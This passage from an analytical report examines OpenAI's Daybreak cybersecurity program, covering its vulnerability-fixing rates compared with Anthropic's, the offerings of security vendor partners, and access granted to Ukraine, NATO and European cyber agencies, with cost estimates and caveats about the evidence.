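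Maintainers' accounts are very positive, though Trail of Bits chose which ones to publish. Patch the Planet found nine new vulnerabilities in four days in one project that had already been through a security audit and received many AI-generated reports. Another maintainer wrote that the findings were all correct and came with patches that needed only minor changes. The same maintainer wrote that other AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project."

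Even good reports leave maintainers with work to do. One maintainer praised the engineer and the findings but added, "It will take us a while to get through them all." Another project now has hundreds of reports to act on, many with proposed fixes.

### How the results compare with Anthropic's

Anthropic has a larger effort to find flaws in open-source software, connected to Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model. In November, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reviewed Anthropic's published ledger of findings and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This would put the fixed share at about 4%, far below Patch the Planet's 24%.

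Anthropic's own count is higher. By November 2, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported, or about 12%, according to Anthropic (2026). In May, the figures were 97 of 1,596, or 6%, as quoted by Openwall (2026).

Part of the difference between 217 and 629 may come from delays in the ledger, because Anthropic reveals a finding's details only after its disclosure window closes. VulnCheck found 15 more fixes in the ledger between September and November, while Anthropic's own total rose by 208 over roughly the same period. Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's reviews, had noticed the mismatch in September and suspected that Anthropic was not checking the ledger carefully enough.

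Anthropic's higher count is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counts accepted patches and Anthropic counts vulnerabilities that maintainers have patched. The reports also go through different checks. Outside security firms reviewed 1,862 of Anthropic's reported findings. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings after discovering that many were duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026). OpenAI's total still includes reports closed during sorting.

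The open-source figures also leave out much of Glasswing's work. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) pointed out, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use Mythos to find and quietly fix flaws in their own products, and those fixes don't appear in the ledger.

The programs differ most in how they work with maintainers. Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 projects, an average of about 7 each. Patch the Planet has worked with 72 projects that agreed to take part, reporting about 29 issues to each on average, and its engineers also write many of the patches. One would expect this approach to produce a higher rate of fixes, but it requires a week of an expert's time per project. Covering 680 projects this way would take one engineer about 13 years, or a team of 13 about a year.

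## Security vendors: the Daybreak Defense Network

An organization that uses Daybreak directly needs an account, OpenAI's approval and someone to act on the results. Many organizations instead pay a company to filter their email, run their firewall or watch their network at night, and may not know which AI models it uses. OpenAI reaches them through the Daybreak Defense Network, a group of security companies that build Daybreak models into their own products and services.

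OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) argues for providing access through security vendors because most organizations want advanced tools to fit the way their teams already work. Their security providers also know their systems, which helps in judging whether a flaw matters. In *Sophos Working with OpenAI on security from AI, with AI*, Peterson adds that most organizations can't hire the specialists or afford the capacity to run such models themselves. Peterson has a commercial interest as chief technology officer of Sophos, which sells the alternative, but the lack of staff at small utilities supports his point. Working through vendors also makes access easier to control, because OpenAI can vet a few dozen companies instead of all their customers.

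A vendor's engineering can matter as much as the model. The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout* described a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen used 18 models to attack a live network. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 finished 15th but rivaled the leader once it had a better harness, the software that connects a model to tools and keeps it on task. The test measured only attacks, and the article noted that nobody had published a test of the benefit to defenders.

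### How the partner program grew

OpenAI started the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program on June 22, 2026, and showed the logos of 28 companies, including security software makers such as CrowdStrike and consultancies such as KPMG. The companies could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber in their products and services, but could not give customers direct access to it.

The partners began cautiously. Millares (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools* that Check Point was still choosing where to use the models and planned to start with tightly controlled defensive tasks. Sophos (2026) started with limited outputs that its analysts would check.

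On August 10, OpenAI opened Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red to partners so approved firms could use the specialized models in work such as penetration testing. OpenAI still called the expansion a "controlled rollout." By late August, Sophos had also been invited to join an extension of the program for managed security services.

By September 3, the program had its current name, and partners announced more than 35 products and services alongside the $1 billion pledge. Some of these were not yet on sale. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes 16 offerings in a line or two each, without prices. Cisco, for example, is "validating" Daybreak in its scanners. The network has kept growing since the pledge. The consultancy TrustedSec joined on October 8, though it described its uses of Daybreak as plans.

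### Built-in models and partner-operated services

Partners can offer Daybreak models through product integrations or managed services. In a product integration, the vendor adds a model to software that the customer's staff already use. Elastic, for instance, uses OpenAI's models to help security teams sort alerts. In a managed service, the vendor's staff operate the model and give the customer the results. The table shows the usual division of work, though contracts can differ.

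| | Product with a built-in model | Service that the partner operates |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds access to the model | The partner | The partner |
| Who works with it | The customer's staff, through the product's features | The partner's analysts |
| Who handles the customer's data | The partner's systems, and OpenAI's if the model runs there | The same systems, plus the partner's analysts |
| Who reviews findings | Usually the customer's staff, sometimes after the partner's analysts | The partner's analysts, then the customer |

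The row on data is the least certain because OpenAI has not described a common rule for what partners may send to its models or how long it keeps the material. TrustedSec says it will settle authorization, data handling and human review separately for each engagement. TechRepublic advises buyers to check what data the tools can access, where a person has to approve an action, and who independently verifies the fixes. A county would also need to ask what its vendor passes on to OpenAI, because its contract is with the vendor.

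### Three offerings in detail

**Cloudflare's Vulnerability Discovery and Remediation.** Cloudflare handles traffic between websites and their visitors, so it can see which parts of a site people use and which parts attackers probe. Its new service combines this information with a review of the site's code. Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues, in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*, describe the process:

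1. The customer authorizes Cloudflare to inspect the code of one application. Cloudflare collects data on the site's traffic, recent attacks and existing protections.
2. AI agents work out which code handles which requests and look for flaws. They pay more attention to busy or recently attacked parts of the site, but every finding needs evidence in the code itself.
3. The service validates the findings and ranks them, giving a higher priority to flaws that attackers are likely to reach.
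4. It proposes a patch and, where possible, a rule for the web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests. The rule can reduce the risk while developers review and release the patch.

The models, including GPT-5.6 Cyber, run on OpenAI's servers. Before sending anything there, Cloudflare removes material unnecessary for the investigation and applies the redactions set for that customer. It logs each action the agents take with their tools. Cloudflare's team validates the results before the customer sees them, and the model cannot apply its own patches or rules.

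The firewall rules would help with some flaws more than others. In the earlier example of a county payment site, a rule could block all access to the forgotten copy that still ran the unpatched code. A rule for the original flaw, which let residents open their neighbors' bills, would be harder to write because a request for a neighbor's bill looks much like a request for one's own.

Cloudflare's two descriptions also differ slightly on customer approval. Sanderson and colleagues write that Cloudflare will deploy firewall rules itself if the customer has authorized it to defend the site. According to Cloudflare (2026), no code fix or rule takes effect without explicit human approval. Both could be true if the customer's general authorization counts as approval, but a customer that wants to check each rule should make sure its contract requires this. Cloudflare offers the service by invitation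 to selected customers on its Enterprise plan and has not published a price.

Sophos is building **Exploit Path Verification** into Managed Risk, a service that helps customers find and manage weaknesses. Customers often have thousands of findings with severity scores, but a score doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the flaw on a particular network. The feature will use information about the customer's patches, network connections, user permissions and defenses to give each finding one of four verdicts: confirmed exploitable, blocked by a control, not reachable, or insufficient evidence.

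For example, a town might have a critical flaw on a file server that no outsider can reach, and two minor flaws that together let an attacker into the payroll system. Sorting by severity would put the file server first. Sophos is designing the feature to recognize such combinations, so the town could fix the payroll problem first. The fourth verdict is also useful because it lets the model avoid guessing when information is missing.

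Sophos will label the verdicts as AI-generated and show the evidence. The feature combines the two types of offering, since the model is part of a product and Sophos analysts will review its results. Sophos has not announced a price or release date. It is developing the feature for large and mid-sized businesses, although it argues that this ability should not belong only to the security teams with the largest budgets.

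**Palo Alto Networks' Frontier AI Exposure Analysis.** Specialists do much more of the work in this service. Experts from Unit 42, the company's research and consulting team, direct models to look for vulnerabilities, leaked passwords and faulty settings. They then test whether an attacker could combine these weaknesses, and they write a plan for fixing the most important ones. Palo Alto Networks says in *Putting OpenAI Cyber Models to Work for Defenders* (2026) that the service uses models from several AI companies and gives each task to the most suitable one. Customers therefore rely less on OpenAI and more on the vendor.

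Palo Alto Networks reports that 36% of the exposures it found don't match any entry in the public CVE catalog of known vulnerabilities, often because they involve several gaps at once. If that is typical, an organization that installs every published update could still have many weaknesses. But the company did not say how many exposures it counted. It published the figure the day it announced adding OpenAI's latest cyber models, so the figure is little evidence of what those models contribute. It gave no price for the service.

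Two other large vendors have also given the specialized models to their own experts first. CrowdStrike (2026) is starting with a consulting service and plans to expand to its main software platform. Mitchell (2026), in *SentinelOne adds OpenAI GPT-5.6-Cyber to AI services*, reported that SentinelOne's analysts validate what the models find in customers' code and in suspicious files. SentinelOne was offering these functions as a private preview in September.

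### What small defenders can get

OpenAI said in its announcement that the more than 35 offerings would bring Daybreak models "into the hands of the enterprise," a term that usually means large organizations. The offerings described above mostly suit such organizations. A village water utility is unlikely to receive an invitation meant for Cloudflare's Enterprise customers or to hire a team like Unit 42.

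SonicWall (2026), which sells firewalls and other security products, says every other vendor in the program serves the top of the market. It sells entirely through more than 17,000 resellers, service providers and distributors. Prasad, in *Frontier AI Belongs with the Defenders Who Keep the Economy Running*, names small clinics and school districts among the organizations SonicWall wants to reach, which are much closer to the groups the pledge is for.

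But SonicWall is exaggerating the contrast. Sophos is in the same program and also serves small businesses, through more than 25,000 partners. When SonicWall joined in June, its plans were at an early stage, with no prices or release dates. They included help with firewall policies, faster sorting of threats and guidance on fixes. It is also unclear which model SonicWall chose, because its press release names GPT-5.5 while Prasad, its product chief, names GPT-5.5-Cyber. The press release is more likely to be right, because GPT-5.5 is the model OpenAI offered partners at the time.

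Small organizations are most likely to benefit through managed service providers (MSPs), local firms that run computers and networks for many clients. A provider that looks after 40 small towns could use the same tools for all of them, and none of the towns would have to apply for Daybreak. Sophos alone works with more than 7,000 such providers, but in August it was still working out what to sell them. In *Sophos, OpenAI Partner to Bring Frontier AI Security to MSPs* (Smith, 2026), Sophos executive Chris Bell described a "commercially viable package" as a goal.

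The provider's skill matters too. In *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, Ticong (2026) advises providers to specify in their contracts which systems they may test and who can authorize advanced actions, and to keep records of what the model did. Ticong also warns firms without offensive security specialists not to treat Daybreak Red as a shortcut into penetration testing. A town with one IT employee would struggle to notice if its provider ignored this advice.

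Another limit for utilities is that none of the 16 descriptions on the network's website mentions industrial equipment such as pump controllers. The descriptions mostly concern cloud systems, websites, software and office networks, and at least five deal partly with risks from AI systems. A water utility could use a partner to protect its email and billing, but would probably need other specialists for the treatment plant.

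A suitable vendor service, where one exists, could be more useful to a small organization than direct access to Daybreak, because the vendor's analysts would check the findings. The customer would still have to get the fixes installed. Vendors' customer numbers don't show how many organizations get this help. Sophos defends more than 625,000 organizations, but only about 40,000 use its managed detection and response service, in which analysts watch for attacks and respond to them. Sophos has not said how often that service uses OpenAI's models.

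### Whether credits can pay for partner products

OpenAI has not said whether organizations can spend their Daybreak credits on partners' products and services. The available wording points in different directions:

- The application form for credits, from OpenAI, warns that applying does not guarantee "partner services." This suggests that some applicants might receive them, but not that credits would pay for them.
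- OpenAI lists the $1 billion commitment and the partner offerings as separate parts of the initiative. However, the $1 billion includes "partnerships," which could mean work with vendors.
- The main website for Daybreak, also from OpenAI, presents working with a partner and applying for credits as separate options and mentions no connection between them.

A utility can most safely assume that credits pay only for its own use of OpenAI's products. OpenAI also invites "supporting organizations" to ask about help but doesn't define the term. If the term includes managed service providers, a provider might be able to receive subsidized access and use it for small clients, provided OpenAI also approved the provider as a partner.

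Even if credits applied to partner services, they might cover only a small part of the bill. Suppose a town pays a vendor $2,000 a month for monitoring, of which $200 covers the vendor's use of OpenAI's models and the rest covers analysts, software and profit. If credits covered only the model use, the town would save $1,200 over six months and still owe $10,800. The service would become affordable only if OpenAI also covered the vendor's other costs or the vendor lowered its price.

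Anthropic has a more explicit arrangement with CrowdStrike. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's customers can buy CrowdStrike's Falcon platform with part of the money they have already committed to spend with Anthropic. Large buyers are still spending their own money, so this is mainly a convenience, but it shows that customers can use a balance held with an AI company to pay for a partner's product. CrowdStrike's announcement with OpenAI the same day included no such option.

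Small customers could also benefit without credits if vendors added the models to existing subscriptions at no extra charge. A school district that already pays for a firewall would get the improvement with an ordinary update. None of the vendors described here has promised this, so the district would have to ask whether its current plan includes the new features.

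## Partner countries: Ukraine, NATO and European cyber agencies

The $1 billion pledge also covers countries outside the United States. On September 3, OpenAI called it a "global commitment" and said it planned to expand its approach to partner countries "in the coming weeks." On September 23 it offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government, and in November it described how NATO and several European cyber agencies were using the program. But most of the European agencies had access before the pledge, and Ukraine is the only partner that reportedly gets Daybreak for free.

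### Partners before and after September 3

OpenAI began approaching foreign governments well before the pledge. In March it was considering supplying AI for NATO's unclassified networks, although Techzine cautioned that the talks might not lead to a deal. It also briefed officials from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) on GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to UNN's *OpenAI presented a new AI-based cyber tool to the US government*.

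In May, OpenAI confirmed South Korea and Japan as partners in GTAC, its access program for government institutions. Digital Today reported that members would get the newest cyber models as they came out. South Korean institutions first had to complete an authorization process, so a country being listed as a partner doesn't prove that its agencies are using the tools.

The list was much longer by July 8. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) named eight countries, along with EU institutions such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI said it had set up all these partnerships in the past month as part of Daybreak. It also mentioned a growing partnership with the British government on cyber defense, testing and evaluation.

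| Date in 2026 | Partner | Development |
|---|---|---|
| By July 8 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, ENISA | OpenAI announces access partnerships |
| September 3 | None named | OpenAI makes the pledge and promises to extend it abroad |
| September 23 | Ukraine | OpenAI offers Daybreak to the government |
| November 2–6 | NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia | Participants in an exercise build AI agents with Daybreak |
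| November 17 | NATO, ENISA, France, Germany, Poland, Ukraine | OpenAI describes their access and some results |

The November announcement added fewer new partners than it seemed to. ENISA, France, Germany and Poland had been partners since the summer. Ukraine appears to be the only country that OpenAI has publicly added since the pledge. NATO may also be new, but it is unclear when its use began. Other governments may have joined without announcing it, since few agencies disclose the tools they use to find their own weaknesses.

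The September 3 promise was also about organizations short of money and staff, which are a different kind of recipient from a national cyber agency with its own Daybreak account.

The named partners are also mostly wealthy countries. None is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, where a small water utility probably has even less to spend on security than one in rural Minnesota.

### What Ukraine gets

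Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, announced the agreement in New York during the UN General Assembly. Public accounts do not name any signatories. OpenAI is working with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation.

The access is for defending civilian infrastructure. OpenAI mentioned attacks on hospitals, the energy sector and telecommunications, and Kushneruk also spoke about water systems. It would be hard to strictly separate civilian from military infrastructure in a country at war, because the same power company or railway serves civilians and soldiers.

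Stan (2026) reported in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* that Ukraine's national incident response team, CERT-UA, handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, or about 16 a day. Kushneruk put the number of attacks at about 15 a day, but the number of attempts was probably much higher, because an incident count leaves out failed attacks that nobody noticed. The total is also a poor measure of damage, since an infected laptop and a regional blackout can each count as one incident.

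In CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (2026), Kushneruk said teams will use the tools to inventory their systems, analyze code and validate vulnerabilities. OpenAI recommends the same first steps to American defenders. The teams also plan to use the tools to respond to incidents, sort threats by urgency and examine logins. These tasks deal with attacks already under way, and they probably take up far more of defenders' time in Kyiv than in a US county.

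Kushneruk says the main benefit is speed, because defenders have to find the few important entries in "thousands and thousands" of logs. For example, if a power company had a million login records from the week before an intrusion, an analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 2,800 hours. If each record took up 50 tokens, a model could read them all for $250 to $1,000 at the token prices assumed earlier. In practice, ordinary filters would remove routine logins before either the analyst or the model started. Someone would still have to check the records the model picked out, and the model could have missed others.

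The Ukrainian government has free access, including to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying a BBC report. Ordinary customers could use Sol too, so Ukraine probably benefits mainly from paying nothing and having fewer everyday defensive requests refused. It is unclear whether Ukraine also has Daybreak Red, how much its teams can use, or when the free access ends.

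In the same article, Rafe Pilling of Sophos called support for Ukraine's strong but overloaded cyber defense team very timely. Pilling is not a neutral observer, because Sophos is one of OpenAI's partners in the Daybreak Defense Network, but the incident count supports his point about the team's workload. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, said large technology companies help Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence they get in return. Ukraine sees many Russian techniques before other countries do, so the arrangement could be worth a lot to OpenAI, depending on what data it can keep.

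MacColl also pointed out that Ukraine already had AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, including Google. Daybreak therefore benefits Ukraine only as far as it improves on those tools, and nobody has published a comparison.

Ukraine's experience also suggests that such tools can't replace emergency practice by staff. Russian military hackers shut down part of the country's power grid in 2015, and Kushneruk conceded that Ukraine was "maybe not so much prepared." In 2025, trains kept running after hackers attacked the railway's computer systems. A railway can do this only if its staff can work without the affected computers, so they have to practice the emergency plan even if a model helps write it.

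OpenAI says the ministry was using Daybreak by November 17. There appear to be no public figures on how many hospitals or power companies have received help, or how many vulnerabilities Ukrainian teams have fixed with Daybreak.

### Whether Ukraine gets $1 billion

CyberScoop's article on the agreement reported that OpenAI was "pledging over $1 billion in subsidized tokens to support the initiative." The article's summary for search engines linked the money even more directly to Ukraine's infrastructure. A reader could easily conclude that Ukraine was getting over $1 billion.

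The sum is almost certainly the global pledge of September 3. OpenAI had announced the same amount 20 days earlier for defenders in the United States and abroad, and it presented the Ukrainian agreement as an offer of access. A second $1 billion for Ukraine alone would have been major news, but the BBC's report, as relayed by InternetUA, mentioned only free access. Nothing in the September 3 announcement supports the word "over" either.

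Ukraine's free use is probably part of the $1 billion, since OpenAI had promised to include partner countries and evidently mentioned the pledge at the event. The size of Ukraine's share is not public.

### What 300 billion tokens would cost

NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs the alliance's communications and computer systems, gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cyber models so they can protect allied networks. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on November 17, put NATO's use at up to 300 billion "raw input and output tokens" a month.

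The table shows the estimated cost at the same two average prices as before. The last two columns are based on the assumption that NATO used the full 300 billion tokens every month for six months.

| Assumed price per million tokens | Cost per month | Cost over six months | Compared with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.5 million | $9 million | 0.9% |
| $20 | $6 million | $36 million | 3.6% |

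NATO's actual costs may be much lower. "Up to" suggests 300 billion was the total for the busiest month, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not specified the period. "Raw" probably means OpenAI counted every token equally, including repeated input that a model had already processed. AI companies usually charge much less for repeated input. If 80% of the tokens were repeated input at a tenth of the $5 price, the monthly bill would fall from $1.5 million to $420,000.

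These estimates also make it very unlikely that OpenAI meant to give Ukraine $1 billion. Even at the higher price, $1 billion would pay for about 28 times as much use as NATO would have in six months if every month matched its busiest.

With 300 billion tokens, NATO could run 3,000 thorough reviews of 100,000-line programs, or about 100 a day. It may have used the tokens differently, for example to search network records for signs of an intrusion.

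The token count indicates that NATO is using the models heavily, but it doesn't measure how much safer NATO's networks have become. An agent that misinterprets a test result and rereads the same files all night can use more tokens than one that finds a serious flaw in an hour. A better model might also do the same job with half the tokens, which would lower the count without reducing security. Spider's Web's *ChatGPT idzie do wojska. NATO ujawnia potężną współpracę z OpenAI* (2026) similarly observed that processing huge amounts of data doesn't show how many vulnerabilities NATO removed.

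Dylan Browne, who runs the NCIA, expects the agency to learn more about token use and costs as it expands. He said this would help it "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions" (Zorz, 2026, *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*). This suggests that NATO pays for its use, or expects to, and would consider other suppliers. OpenAI has not announced a subsidy for NATO.

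NATO is also a poor fit for a program meant for organizations with small security budgets. In *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says*, Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026) cite an official who said the alliance's cyber defense spending has risen tenfold. They also reported that attackers had used AI in recent break-ins to American and Canadian systems, so NATO clearly needs better tools, but it can probably afford them.

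### AI agents at Crossed Swords

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, Estonia, runs an annual exercise called Crossed Swords. The 2026 exercise took place from November 2 to 6, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026). More than 250 specialists from over 40 countries took part, so some came from outside the 32-member alliance.

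The organizers added a training track on AI agents for the first time. Participants built agents, used them in a simulated conflict and judged how well they did. They worked with both Daybreak and models that ran locally, and OpenAI helped them, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026). The training emphasized human oversight.

The exercise is further from the pledge's purpose than any other work abroad that OpenAI has described. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as offensive training that combines cyberattacks with conventional military operations. OpenAI presents Daybreak as a program for defenders, which is partly compatible with such training. Defenders also need to practice attacks, and the organizers could give the authorization Daybreak Red requires, since the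 simulated networks are their own. But someone who learns to direct an attacking agent in Tallinn could use the same skill in a real operation.

OpenAI's published limits on military work don't make clear where such training should stop. In July, OpenAI listed three restrictions in its agreement with the US Department of War: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It called them consistent with the principles that govern all its national security partnerships. None of the three obviously rules out a cyberattack in which people make the decisions.

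The exercise gave many specialists valuable practical experience with agents. It would have been more useful to outsiders if the organizers had also published how the agents compared with human teams, or Daybreak with the local models, on the same tasks, but no such comparison appears to be public.

### The ENISA and CERT-EU review

The best numbers on the quality of AI findings in Europe come from a joint review by ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that helps protect the EU's institutions from cyberattacks. In April, CERT-EU had argued in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that defenders gain most by using AI systematically, above all on their own applications and the open-source projects they contribute to, where they can fix flaws before release. For commercial software, they can report flaws to the vendor and set up other protections while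 they wait for a patch.

ENISA and CERT-EU examined 27 software projects using the Codex Security plugin and several advanced models, including OpenAI models available through Daybreak. Software maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed about 84 of them (95%) as genuine, according to OpenAI's summary of the agencies' November report.

This result is impressive, particularly because the maintainers made the judgments. It looks much better than curl's experience with Anthropic's scanning service, though the comparison may be unfair to Anthropic because a "genuine issue" could include an ordinary bug.

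The 95% figure also leaves several important questions open:

- It covers only the issues that maintainers assessed. If the tools had produced 300 potential issues and the agencies had sent on the 88 most convincing, the share of genuine issues among all 300 could be much lower.
- It is not a measure of how many flaws the models missed. A tool that reported one real flaw and overlooked 50 would score 100%.
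- It combines several models. OpenAI gave no separate confirmation rate for its own, so the result is good evidence for AI-assisted review in general and weaker evidence for Daybreak.
- A confirmed issue can be minor, and it can remain unfixed. The confirmation rate depends on neither how serious an issue is nor whether anyone has repaired it.

The review also tested source code, not live applications, as Fox and Lion noted, citing the publication The Defiant. Code review can uncover a missing permission check, but not a leaked administrator password, a misconfigured firewall or an old server that is still online. In the earlier example of the county payment site, it would have found the flaw that exposed residents' bills but not the forgotten copy of the site.

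An attack on the European Commission soon showed why live systems matter. *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026) reported on November 20 that the Commission had taken some services offline to contain the attack and had no evidence of a data breach. There is no public indication that a flaw in any of the 27 projects played a part, so the attack doesn't count against the review. But an attack can still disrupt an institution's services even if its code has been carefully checked.

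OpenAI also said that ENISA used its models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use. Fixes are available for all four, but the institutions still have to install them. The four may or may not be among the 84 issues from the review. This result is stronger evidence for OpenAI's models than the 95% figure because no other company's models were credited with it.

### Six flaws in MikroTik routers

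Poland has the most complete public example. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system for MikroTik's network equipment. CERT Polska's researchers directed the work, tested the findings on real systems and reported them to MikroTik. The company released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had seen.

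The last step sets this case apart because CERT Polska could test the fixes against real attacks. According to Spider's Web, attackers were already using some of the flaws against network devices. CERT Polska also tested on working equipment, unlike the ENISA and CERT-EU review. Experienced researchers chose the target and checked the results, so it is uncertain how much credit the models deserve, and a town with one IT employee could not have done the same with the same tools.

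But that town may well benefit. MikroTik's routers are popular with small businesses and local internet providers, and every owner who installs the update gets the protection without applying for Daybreak. A national agency that fixes widely used equipment may help small operators more than credits they lack the staff to use.

The weak point is installing patches. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) cites an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. Many small organizations depend on such providers for updates. If providers patch routers as slowly, some of these organizations will stay exposed to a publicly known flaw for more than three months after the fix is available.

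### Dependence on American suppliers

The US government can influence whether foreign agencies get the models at all, a risk that American counties don't face. In July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington was deciding which allies could use models with strong cyber abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos. A European agency could therefore lose a tool because of a trade dispute or a change of policy, even if it had paid its bills and followed the rules.

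An EU action plan published by the Council of the EU notes that existing models, including open ones, can already improve Europe's defenses, but that the most advanced cyber capabilities mainly come from outside the EU.

European agencies have some ways to reduce this risk. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. This possible alternative to OpenAI protects the agency from a price increase or technical failure at one company, but not from a US government decision, because both companies are American. Local models like those at Crossed Swords offer more independence. They are probably less capable than the best restricted models, but Brockman estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind, so the gap may be fairly small.

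### Who gets subsidized access abroad

The table lists access to Daybreak separately from help paying for it. A partner marked "None announced" may be paying full price, getting a discount or using the models for free under private terms.

| Partner | Daybreak access | Subsidy | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Offered September 23, in use by November 17 | Reportedly free; amount and end date not public | Government teams that defend civilian infrastructure |
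| NATO institutions | In use by November 17 | None announced | Specialists who protect NATO's networks |
| Crossed Swords | During the exercise | Support from OpenAI; terms not public | Participants in the track on AI agents |
| ENISA | Partner by July 8 | None announced | The EU agency's own experts |
| France, Germany, Poland | Partners by July 8 | None announced | National cyber agencies |
| Australia, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea | Partners by July 8 | None announced | Government institutions |

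Ukraine comes closest to what OpenAI promised on September 3. Its defenders protect hospitals and power companies under severe pressure, and they reportedly pay nothing. Even there, the agreement is with a national government that has years of experience against Russian hackers. It is unclear whether a small Ukrainian water company can use Daybreak itself or must wait for help from a government team.

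Help from a government team might work better. A ministry team could, for example, check a hospital's booking system with the hospital's permission and send its IT staff a tested fix. The hospital would not need its own Daybreak account or anyone who could direct an AI agent. OpenAI normally forbids organizations from using Daybreak for outside customers, but an agreement to protect a country's civilian infrastructure would make little sense if government teams could test only their own systems.

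OpenAI has said even less about small operators in other countries. It has not named any foreign water utility, community bank or local government that has received credits. In its September 3 announcement, OpenAI invited infrastructure operators, nonprofits and local governments to ask about help and did not restrict the invitation to the United States. But the list of priority groups is part of Daybreak for America, and OpenAI has not published a similar list for any other country. A Polish water company could reasonably apply, but it can't tell whether OpenAI has set aside any credits for companies like it.
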